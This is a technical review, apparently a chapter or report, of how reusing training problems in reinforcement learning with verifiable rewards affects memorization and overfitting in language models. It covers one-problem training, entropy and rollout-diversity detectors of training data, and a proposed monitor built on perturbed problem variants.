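With a total of 50,000 problem presentations, for example, a model could train on 50,000 problems once, 2,000 problems 25 times or 500 problems 100 times. Each run used its own random subset of a large collection of mathematics problems. In every run, each pass went from easy problems to hard ones.

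The wider study covered Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but the reuse experiment used only the 7-billion-parameter base and instruction-tuned models. The experiment measured "test loss", which here means the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. These problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Tan and colleagues found that test loss was about the same at every level of reuse up to 25 passes. It got moderately worse above 25 passes, and there was clear overfitting at 100. The larger runs described earlier, including *Logic-RL* at roughly six passes, stayed well below 25. But the 13-pass run on formal verification had a lower reward on held-out problems than on its training problems, so 25 passes is not a safe limit for every task.

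Small harms could also have gone undetected, because repeated runs with the 7-billion-parameter models in the main experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Larger models might memorize after fewer passes, which this experiment did not test.

Another limitation of the design is that a run with 100 passes repeats its problems more often but also covers far fewer of them. Held-out accuracy could therefore fall because the model memorized the 500 problems it trained on, or because those 500 did not require some of the methods that the held-out problems do.

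### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. This repetition also lets the model keep learning from a problem it almost always solves. At 99% accuracy, about 10 of the 128 groups of rollouts would still contain a failure at every step, and so would still provide a training signal.

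Training on the best single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same result.

Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept improving. Training on one problem raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on another raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The entropy bonus seems to have been important, because without it there was little improvement after step 150.

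Wang and colleagues report overfitting at about step 1,400 for one problem and step 1,800 for the other. By step 1,400, the model had made more than 1.4 million attempts at the first problem. Its responses to that problem had become long, unintelligible mixtures of languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its responses to test problems were still readable, and at step 1,860 it solved 74% of MATH-500. Wang and colleagues therefore use "overfitting" to mean unintelligible reasoning on the training problem, while Tan and colleagues use it to mean worse results on held-out problems.

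Most of the improvement did not require learning any mathematics. Before training, the model often failed to present a final answer properly or repeated itself until it reached its output limit. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 65%, roughly four fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the same problem.

The results also depend on the model. The table shows average percent accuracy on the six benchmarks by number of training problems. A dash means Wang and colleagues give no average.

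| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on 1,209 for the Qwen2.5-Math models, but not for Qwen2.5-1.5B or the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model began to decline after about 100 steps on one problem and improved for longer with 4 or 16. Llama began to decline before step 200 in almost every run. Training stayed stable for longer with 1,209 problems than with a few for both DeepSeek and Llama, so repetition may have contributed to the decline.

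These figures come from the best checkpoint (saved version) of each run, chosen by its scores on the same six benchmarks. This selection slightly inflates every run's scores and hides any later decline.

### A wrong answer that the model learned

One problem that Wang and colleagues used is about wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

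The constant of proportionality is 4 ÷ (2 × 8³) = 1/256. The cube of the speed is 32 × 256 ÷ 4 = 2,048, so the speed is about 12.7. The answer key gives 12.8, which is wrong.

Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. After fewer than 100 steps of training with the faulty key, it answered 12.8 almost every time. An accurate calculation does not give 12.8, so the model must have learned it from the reward. Srivastava and colleagues similarly found models repeating benchmark answers from a faulty key, but here the training that caused the behavior is known.

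Wang and colleagues then tried other answers in the key. The table shows each run's best accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 36.0% before training.

| Rewarded answer | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original key) | Yes | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0 |
| A huge number the model never guessed | No | 64.4 |

Learning to answer 4 did more harm than never earning a reward, but that run's best score was still 21 points above the starting model's. This result is somewhat uncertain because the best checkpoint may come from before the model had fully learned the wrong answer. The 12.8 result is more reliable because the model still scored 74% long after it had settled on that answer.

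### The same 32 problems at every step

Baroian and Berger designed a method that returns to problems the model solves about half the time, since these give the strongest updates. The method waits a set number of steps before reusing a problem. In tests on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, waits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps all worked about equally well. Baroian and Berger had expected the shortest wait to cause overfitting.

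The model then trained on the same 32 problems at every step, with 16 rollouts for each. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was at least as high as when it trained on the full pool of about 13,000 problems. At 32 problems per step, one pass through the full pool takes about 400 steps. In the same number of steps, the model trains on each problem in the small pool about 400 times.

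Baroian and Berger consider these tests invalid because Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, as Wu and colleagues also found. A high score is therefore weak evidence that 32 problems are enough, and Baroian and Berger do not conclude that repetition is harmless.

For their main results, the researchers used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B and reused each problem at most 15 times before returning it to the general pool. Reused problems made up as much as three quarters of a batch. Accuracy at first rose faster than in ordinary training but leveled off sooner. In two of the three comparisons, they ran ordinary training longer, and it leveled off about 2 points higher. They suspect overfitting to a small number of problems, but they ran each setting only once and tried few other settings, so the cause is uncertain.

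### Sudden overfitting under replay

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a sharper kind of overfitting in *Forking*. They trained small language models to predict the next token, some with extra lookup tables that held learned entries for sequences of two or three tokens.

During the first pass through the text, loss fell on both the training text and held-out text. (Loss here measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is not the "test loss" of Tan and colleagues.) When the second pass began, training loss kept falling but held-out loss did not, and the gap between them widened abruptly at the start of each new pass. Without the tables, the gap stayed very small by comparison, even over 20 passes.

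The damage was worst for rare sequences. If a sequence has only one continuation in the training text, each pass makes that continuation more probable and all others less probable. To test this, Yu and colleagues excluded a random 2% of three-token sequences from the training loss during the second pass. The gap for those sequences grew by only 0.007, compared with 1.018 when they were included, so the model was memorizing each sequence largely separately.

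Yu and colleagues also tested RLVR-MATH, a set of mathematics problems released with *Tulu 3* for reinforcement learning. They appended the reference answer to each problem and trained the model to predict every token, including those in the question, rather than running RLVR. Without rollouts or rewards, nothing like a zero advantage could stop the training on text the model already knew.

The final gap was 0.509, or 0.434 when the tables were frozen. At 0.509, the model gave the actual next token about 40% less probability in held-out text than in training text. This is a reason to watch for similar jumps when RLVR reuses problems, but it is not evidence that they occur, and few open models have such tables.

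Accuracy can improve while the gap between training and held-out loss grows. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning models for more passes over the same worked solutions improved their benchmark results, even though loss on held-out text rose. The improvement leveled off once the models could predict almost every token of the training solutions. In those experiments, models that memorized more of the training text also did better on other problems.

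### Why the timing differs

The number of times a model trains on each problem explains little of the disagreement (see the table). For Wang and colleagues, this count comes from the batch size and the number of steps.

| Experiment | Times the model met each problem | What happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 25 | No clear harm to held-out accuracy |
| Tan and colleagues | 100 | Clearly worse held-out accuracy |
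| Wang and colleagues, 1,209 problems | about 106 (step 1,000) | Benchmark accuracy stopped improving much |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | about 179,000 (step 1,400) | Unintelligible reasoning on that problem, with benchmark accuracy still high |
| Baroian and Berger, 32 problems | once per step | No harm to benchmark accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues, models with tables | 2 | Sudden rise in the loss gap |

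Much of the difference comes from what each team measured. Tan and colleagues tested whether a small pool of problems worked as well as a large one for the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues looked for when the model's responses to its training problem became incoherent. A run could overfit by the first measure long before it did by the second.

The choice of model also matters. The runs that tolerated the most repetition used Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen2.5-Math can recall many MATH-500 problems from pretraining. Such a model can improve on the benchmark by presenting its answers better or by recalling more of them, and training on one problem may be enough to cause either. One-problem training compares less well on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the Qwen2.5 models came out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 4.1 points there after training on one problem and 7.9 points after training on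 1,209, though the difference is only about one contest problem.

Wang and colleagues ranked all 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier run, and chose their two main examples from near the top of the list. Many lower-ranked problems worked almost as well, but one that was too hard for the model raised MATH-500 accuracy by only 9 points. Reducing the sail problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, also made it less useful for training. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) constructs a single problem that combines several subjects, and this problem worked better than any of the natural problems it was compared with. Random subsets, like those of Tan and colleagues, don't benefit from this kind of selection or design.

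Details of the algorithm, including the entropy bonus and the division by the standard deviation, may also matter. No experiment here varied these details together with the model and the number of passes, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### What held-out accuracy would miss

Held-out accuracy cannot show how a model solves the problems it trained on, because it is measured on other problems. For example, the model learned a wrong answer to the sail problem while its benchmark scores doubled.

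Memorization can go unnoticed in a larger pool for the same reason. Suppose a model solves 40% of both the pool and an equally hard held-out set before training, then 95% of the pool and 60% of the held-out set afterwards. The held-out results alone show a healthy gain of 20 points. Comparing them with the training accuracy reveals a 35-point gap but doesn't show what caused it.

Testing the model on variants of the trained problems would help to explain why it does better on them than on held-out problems. If it solves 95% of the originals but only 60% of the versions with new numbers, the extra 35 points depended on the original numbers, and the model has probably memorized answers. If it solves 90% of the new versions, it has learned methods that still work when the numbers change but don't help much with other problems. Changing the structure of the problems could then show whether the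 model applies those methods even where they no longer work. The held-out problems need the same changes so that they can serve as controls.

Variants can also show which problems the model has memorized. Held-out accuracy may not change if the model has memorized only 50 problems out of 5,000.

Tan, Wang, Baroian and their colleagues report no tests of this kind, though the sail problem would be easy to alter. If the pressure is 40 pounds instead of 32, the cube of the speed is 2,560 and the speed is about 13.7. A model that still answers 12.8 is repeating what it memorized, while one that answers 13.8 may have learned to overestimate cube roots, which would affect other problems too.

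If the model answers 13.7 on the variant, it can still do the calculation and has learned an exception for the one problem it practiced. The perturbation gap would then be zero, because the model solves the variant and the faulty key marks its answer to the original, 12.8, as correct. Only checking the key would reveal the memorized answer.

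## Signs of memorization in the variety of a model's answers

A model that has memorized a solution will probably write much the same text each time it attempts the problem. A tester can check for this repetition without writing any variants, by sampling several rollouts for one problem and comparing them. But reinforcement learning makes models repeat themselves on almost every problem, including ones they have never seen.

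### Three kinds of variety

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. At each position the model gives every possible token a probability *p*, and the entropy is

token entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over all possible tokens)

Suppose a model solving Maya's pencil problem can only write "multiply" or "add" next. If each word has a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, at 99% and 1% it is 0.06, and at 100% and 0% it is zero. Researchers usually report the average entropy over all the positions in a response.

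The same formula can measure the variety of final answers, with *p* as the share of rollouts that give each answer. If 16 of 32 rollouts answer 41 and the other 16 answer 20, the answer entropy is 0.69. If all 32 answer 41, it is zero, no matter how much their reasoning differs.

Rollout diversity is how much whole solutions differ from one another. It can be high even if every rollout ends with the answer 41, since one rollout might multiply 4 by 12 while another adds 12 four times. Nearly identical solutions with different arithmetic slips in the last line have low rollout diversity but several final answers.

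### Why training narrows all three

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a feedback loop. Rewards make successful tokens more probable, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new ways to succeed, and reinforces an even narrower set of them. Researchers call it entropy collapse when entropy falls close to zero.

In the example above, suppose "multiply" has a probability of 90% and leads to the right answer more often than "add". Training makes "multiply" even more probable, and entropy falls. If "add" worked better, entropy would rise at first, as the two probabilities moved closer together, and then fall once "add" became the more probable option. Penalizing wrong rollouts tends to raise entropy, because they consist mostly of tokens that had a high probability, and lowering it shifts probability to the alternatives.

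In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on subsets of tokens chosen by advantage. The model's final entropy was 0.015 when they used only tokens with positive or zero advantage, and 0.88 when they used only tokens with negative or zero advantage.

Whole solutions become more alike too, because the tokens include the choice of method, and the answers converge because the reward favors one answer. Jin and colleagues also measured the variety of short phrases in the model's responses to the 2024 AIME problems. Across four runs that encouraged or discouraged entropy to different degrees, the average correlation between phrase variety and entropy was 0.87.

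### Uncertain words, settled answers

The three measures do not always move together. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from several models before and after RLVR. In every comparison, accuracy rose and answer entropy fell. But for ProRL, a small model with an unusually long training run, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. DAPO-32B showed the same pattern, with token entropy rising from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy falling from 1.61 to 0.61.

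This is possible because many token choices don't affect the answer. A model can alternate between "so" and "therefore", or between two valid methods, and still reach 41 every time. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that RLVR mainly changes the entropy of tokens that already had high entropy, and that the entropy of the highest-entropy tokens tends to increase.

The training algorithm probably also matters. ProRL and DAPO-32B both raised GRPO's usual 20% limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one update, which helps rare tokens become common. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. A developer who uses this setting could see healthy token entropy while the model's answers, or its solutions to particular problems, stop varying.

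### Why low entropy is weak evidence

Low entropy is a sign of skill as well as memorization. A model that has learned to multiply, for example, should be nearly certain that 4 × 12 is 48. Training also lowers entropy on problems well outside the training pool. Jin and colleagues found that the model's entropy when reading problems fell on their AIME test questions and, to a lesser extent, on an instruction-following test that had little to do with the training. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports lower answer entropy after RLVR at every difficulty level. On questions that the original model almost never solved, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

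*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy also combines correct and failed rollouts, reasoning and formatting, and the effects of length. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), entropy fell most on tokens unrelated to the task. For instance, a model would look more certain if it had only stopped switching between languages.

One experiment links falling entropy with overfitting to the training pool. Jin and colleagues varied how many times the model updated its weights on each batch of rollouts. Going from one update to four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 and raised the training reward by about 10 percentage points, but it raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than 1 point. Most of the extra reward apparently did not carry over to other problems, though this can be inferred only by comparing training and test results, not from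 entropy alone. When the same team cut the pool from about 17,000 problems to 616 similar ones, entropy ended nearly as low, at 0.024, but test accuracy was slightly higher than with the full pool.

High entropy does not rule out shortcuts either. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compares two rewards on the task of finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Rewarding only the answer made entropy drop sharply, while adding a reward for format kept it high. Both models reached similar accuracy, apparently by using similar shortcuts. The model with higher entropy wrote Python code in nearly every response but did not work through the code to get its answer.

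### Asking the model for a different solution

Tao and colleagues found that entropy alone did not distinguish problems a model had trained on from new ones, because the model produced long stretches of near-certain tokens on both. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can reason differently from usual when asked.

1. The model solves the problem, always choosing its most probable next token, and the tester records the entropy at each position.
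2. The tester shows the model the problem again along with its solution, asks for a different approach, and records the entropies of the new response.
3. The tester compares the two lists of entropies. If they are very similar, the model probably trained on the problem.

The score is

score = [sum of *a* × *b* ÷ (√(sum of *a*²) × √(sum of *b*²))] × (shorter length ÷ longer length)

where *a* and *b* are the entropies at the same position in the two responses. Zeros fill the missing positions in the shorter one. The part in square brackets is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists have the same shape.

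Suppose the first response has four tokens, with entropies of 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0. If the second has three, with entropies of 0.4, 0 and 0.3, the cosine similarity is 0.24 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96, and the score is 0.96 × 3/4 = 0.72. If the second response instead has entropies of 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the model was uncertain at different positions, and the score is 0.12 ÷ 0.25 = 0.48.

When Tao and colleagues left out the first solution and just asked for an unconventional approach, the method did little better than guessing. Rewording the request for a different solution made little difference.

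A score can also be high because the problem has only one sensible solution. A model asked for another way to compute 4 × 12 − 7, for example, may have to repeat itself. A low score can also mislead, because the formula compares entropies position by position. An extra sentence at the start of the second response shifts everything after it, even if the reasoning is the same.

### Comparing 32 solutions

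Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) examined rollout diversity directly in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for about six epochs and counted three-word phrases that recurred in at least half of a problem's rollouts. The table shows the counts for phrases that were part of the reasoning, such as pieces of equations.

| Training step | Problems in the pool | Unseen problems |
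|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

At step 50, the model repeated itself almost equally often on practiced and unseen problems. By step 200, it repeated itself 34% more on practiced problems than on unseen ones. But repetition on unseen problems had also quadrupled, so most of the increase did not come from having seen a particular problem.

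For most problems in the pool, the rollouts formed two to four clusters, each with a different solution method. An average over all pairs of rollouts would mix the small distances within clusters with the large ones between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed Min-kNN Distance to measure how close each rollout is to its nearest neighbor.

The method samples 32 rollouts for a problem and calculates the edit distance between every pair. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. (Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1/4.) For each rollout, the method keeps only the distance to the most similar other rollout. The final score is the average of the 10 smallest of these 32 values:

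Min-kNN Distance = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₀) ÷ 10

Take four rollouts, A, B, C and D, and average the 2 smallest values instead of 10. The distances are:

- A to B: 0.1
- A to C: 0.6
- A to D: 0.7
- B to C: 0.5
- B to D: 0.8
- C to D: 0.4

A and B are each other's nearest neighbors, at a distance of 0.1. C and D are each 0.4 from their nearest neighbors. The two smallest of these distances are both 0.1, so the score is 0.1, which is low enough to show that A and B are near-copies. The average distance over all six pairs is 0.52, which would not show this.

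This method needs only the model's text, while Self-Critique needs its probabilities. It took more computing time in one test, at 6.65 seconds per problem compared with 2.22 for Self-Critique. Zhang and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so the method compares only the beginnings of responses from models that reason at length. Models often start by restating the problem, and restating a long problem word for word could by itself produce a low distance.

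### How well the methods detect training problems

Both teams report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen problem from the model's training set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen problem the model did not train on. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. If three trained problems have distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and three unseen ones have 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the trained problem has the lower distance in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

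Tao and colleagues built the RL-MIA benchmark to test Self-Critique. MIA stands for membership inference attack, which is an attempt to find out whether something was in a model's training data. They mixed half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests into a pool of about 46,000 mathematics problems and kept the other half unseen. They did much the same with two kinds of generated puzzles, one of them Knights and Knaves. Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

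These test sets are small. Each AIME test compares 15 problems with 15 others. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.72 from so few problems has a standard error of about 0.09. For a test with 50 puzzles on each side, the researchers report a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.76 for one result of 0.67.

In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Self-Critique's average AUC across eight models was 0.51, no better than guessing, while Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.70. Four of those models followed the RL-MIA recipe for the puzzles. Self-Critique averaged 0.50 on these four, compared with 0.66 on the puzzles in its own paper. The limit of 1,024 tokens may have lowered its results, since two responses that both reach the limit have the same length and the score loses part of its information. Methods also commonly do better in tests run by their inventors, so the Min-kNN Distance result calls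 for the same caution until another team tests it.

Results on programming problems were weaker. On a model trained on both subjects, Min-kNN Distance had an AUC of 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code, and Self-Critique had 0.75 and 0.47. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because code allows more varied solutions. Edit distance also counts a renamed variable as a change each time it appears, so two programs that differ only in variable names can have a large edit distance.

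### Were the unseen problems just harder?

For each of the four public models they compared, Zhang and colleagues drew 300 trained problems from that model's pool. The 300 unseen problems came from other sources: 60 from AIME contests, 100 from BeyondAIME (which is meant to be harder than AIME), 100 from an olympiad collection and 40 from MATH-500. A model usually writes more varied solutions to problems it finds hard, whether or not it has seen them. Some of the difference in distance could therefore come from difficulty, or from the style of each source.

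The results show signs of this. Perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable a text is under a model, reached an AUC of 0.72 on two of the public models, close to Min-kNN Distance's 0.75 and 0.76. On the generated puzzles, where trained and unseen problems are of the same kind, perplexity's AUC fell to between 0.44 and 0.59. The gap between mathematics and code may have a similar cause, because the unseen mathematics problems all came from BeyondAIME while the unseen code problems came from an ordinary validation set.

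The puzzle results are the best evidence that Min-kNN Distance detects more than difficulty. Its AUC on those four models was 0.80, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.57, an average of 0.68. With 50 puzzles on each side, the 0.57 is not distinguishable from chance (0.5), but the other three are.

A fairer test would draw trained and unseen problems at random from one source. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH-500 in *From Representation to Readout*, though they measured accuracy and probability instead of diversity. They used only problems that the model sometimes solved, putting 64 in the training pool and holding out 64 others. After RLVR, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the trained problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones, so the decline on unseen problems contributed more to the gap. Detectors based on the probability of the reference solutions did no better than chance,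 with an AUC that stayed near 0.50. The same kind of detector reached 0.91 after two epochs of supervised fine-tuning.

The version of the model from before RLVR can serve as a control here too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much a model's success rate and behavior changed on each problem, and reached an AUC of about 0.8. The method works less well on problems the original model already solved reliably, since training has little left to change. A developer has the earlier version and could also subtract its Min-kNN Distance from the trained model's.

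### Exposure is not memorization

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword 300 training problems for DAPO-32B and ran their detector again. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. They conclude that the signal does not depend on the exact wording, which could help detect benchmarks that were paraphrased before training.

The result is less helpful for detecting memorized solutions. A model would still write similar rollouts after the rewording if it had memorized the answer or the method, or if it had practiced a general method until it applied it the same way every time. Low diversity is a sign that the model has practiced a problem, not that it would fail if the numbers changed. The paraphrase test also can't rule out that the rollouts are similar because the problem is easy, since an easy problem is still easy after rewording.

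The signal also appeared in OpenR1-Distill-7B, which was trained on another model's written solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.76 when they tried to detect which problems were used in that training.

Knowing which problems a model saw in training helps an outsider who suspects that the developer trained on a benchmark. The developer already knows which problems are in the training pool, but not which ones the model could still solve if they were changed. To find that out, the developer needs to combine the diversity scores with perturbed variants.

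### Weak for one problem, strong for a group

An AUC of 0.70 means different things for a single problem and for a whole pool. Suppose the scores of trained and unseen problems follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with equal spread. The AUC then depends only on *s*, the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(*s* ÷ √2)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to *s* = 0.74, so the two curves overlap heavily. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies 64% of problems correctly, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A threshold that wrongly flags no more than 5% of unseen problems catches only 18% of the trained ones.

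Averages over many problems are much more precise. With 300 problems on each side, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(1/300 + 1/300), or 0.082 standard deviations. A shift of 0.74 standard deviations is about nine times that, far too large to be chance. Even with 30 problems on each side, the same shift would be nearly three standard errors.

A developer could therefore use rollout diversity to tell whether a model behaves differently on its pool than on a set of control problems, but not to identify which problems it has memorized. The comparison works only if the controls are as hard as the pool.

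### Entropy thresholds as early warnings

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) proposes two thresholds that developers could use as alarms for low entropy. The first flags a model whose entropy is below 0.18 before reinforcement learning. The second flags a run if entropy falls by more than 50% between steps 10 and 150.

Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were fine-tuned on worked programming solutions for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then each was trained with 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows the entropy readings from the run used to set the thresholds. The last column shows the best share of test problems solved in at least one of ten attempts, averaged over three runs.

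| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before RLVR | Fall by step 150 | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | 48.1% |

Before RLVR, more fine-tuning raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7%, but after RLVR, the more heavily fine-tuned versions performed worse. Aphale and Liu explain that a model with little variety tends to write eight similar rollouts that all fail, in which case GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. When the most heavily fine-tuned version had fallen to a 2% success rate, about 85% of its groups of eight contained no successes (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85).

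The thresholds caught the worst version and would have saved most of the computing spent on it. But neither caught the version with 3.8 epochs, which was second worst, and the first threshold flagged the version with 1.9 epochs, which was second best. Aphale and Liu say the thresholds suit this model and are not universal. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where the average entropy never fell below 0.18 before RLVR, all four versions they tested improved. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also gives reason for caution, since one of the training methods it compares ended with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy.

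Raising entropy artificially did not help. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing to the version trained for 5.8 epochs. This technique trains a model to leave a little probability on every token. The model's accuracy before RLVR jumped to 60%, but after RLVR it solved only 21.4% of test problems within ten attempts, the worst result of all the versions. The extra probability had gone to random tokens rather than to alternative solutions.

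The alarm is meant to flag runs that are about to stop learning, which is a different problem from memorization. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the start of a response, and only on test problems kept out of the pool. A model could therefore memorize much of its pool without triggering the alarm.

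## Building a check that runs during training

A developer who sets problems aside before training starts can compare the model's performance on trained and control problems during the run, early enough to act on the result.

The monitor described here is a design based on the evidence so far. No lab or open project seems to have reported using one like it, although labs' technical reports could contain an example.

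### The monitor step by step

1. Before training, remove duplicates from the pool and draw 400 problems at random as controls. From the rest of the pool, which the model will train on, draw another 400 to track.
2. Write two variants of each of these 800 problems, one renumbered and one with a changed structure. The writers should not know which problems are controls.
3. Verify every variant's answer by some means other than the grader, such as a template's formula or a second person.
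4. Keep the controls and all the variants out of training.
5. Test the starting model on four groups: tracked originals, tracked variants, control originals and control variants.
6. Repeat the test at preset checkpoints, such as after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, with new rollouts but the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit.
7. At each checkpoint, calculate the double difference (the gap on tracked problems minus the gap on controls) and compare it with the starting model's.

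Suppose the starting model solves 50% of the tracked originals and 45% of their variants, and 50% of the control originals and 47% of their variants. The double difference is 5 − 3 = 2 points, which must be chance, since the model has not trained on either group yet. After eight epochs, it solves 80% of the tracked originals and 62% of their variants, and 64% of the control originals and 59% of their variants. The double difference is now 18 − 5 = 13 points, 11 more than at the start.

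The random draw makes the two groups equally hard on average, which isn't guaranteed if the controls come from another source. But related problems have to stay in the same group. If a program generated 50 problems from one template and the draw splits them, the model will in effect train on its controls.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training problems gives nearly the same score as training directly on its test problems. A habit that suits only one source would therefore also raise scores on controls from that source, so those controls could miss it. A few hundred problems from elsewhere would show whether the improvement extends beyond that source.

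It may also be worth drawing more of both groups from hard problems. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) finds that when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, models memorized them more strongly if the training question was harder.

The closest published precedent for the monitor comes from supervised training. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on science passages and compared the perplexity of each passage with that of a paraphrase. Before training, the ratio of paraphrase perplexity to original perplexity was 2.204. A higher ratio suggests that the model has learned the wording and not just the facts, so Choi looked for the last epoch at which the ratio was no higher than at the start. At the highest learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning raised the ratio to 2.94 within one epoch. For training that replays its data, including reinforcement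 learning, Yu and colleagues recommend monitoring the gap between training and held-out loss, though their evidence comes from next-token prediction.

### How large an effect it can find

Only pairs in which the model solves one version and fails the other contribute to the perturbation gap. If a share *d* of the pairs disagree in this way, and each group has *n* pairs, then

standard error of the double difference ≈ √(2 × *d* ÷ *n*)

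With 400 problems per group and 15% of pairs disagreeing, the standard error is √(0.30 ÷ 400), or about 2.7 points. At the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The monitor would therefore detect a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.7 points, four times in five. It would detect an effect of 4 points only about three times in ten, and raising that to four times in five would take about 1,500 problems per group.

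An 8-point effect can represent a lot of memorization. If a model's skill alone solves 60% of the problems, memorized answers can help only with the other 40%. If the model is equally likely to have memorized easy and hard problems, memorizing a share *m* of the pool raises its score by *m* × 40 points. An 8-point effect then means it has memorized 20% of the pool.

As the model improves, the same amount of memorization becomes harder to detect. At 90% skill, an 8-point effect requires memorizing 80% of the pool, and at 95% the effect cannot exceed 5 points. The double difference can therefore shrink during a run even if the model forgets nothing. To reduce this ceiling effect, the developer can calculate the double difference separately for problems the starting model rarely solved, as long as they use different rollouts to choose those problems and to measure starting accuracy.

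### Several rollouts per problem

Some pairs disagree only because the model solves each version some of the time. Suppose this accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points, and lasting differences between originals and variants account for the other 5. With *k* rollouts of each version, the 0.15 in the formula becomes 0.05 + 0.10 ÷ *k*.

| Rollouts per version | Standard error at one checkpoint | Effect found four times in five | Standard error of the change since the start |
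|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

Figures are in percentage points. The last column assumes that the lasting differences don't change during training, so they cancel when the developer subtracts the starting value. With one rollout, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes, but with four it makes the test more precise.

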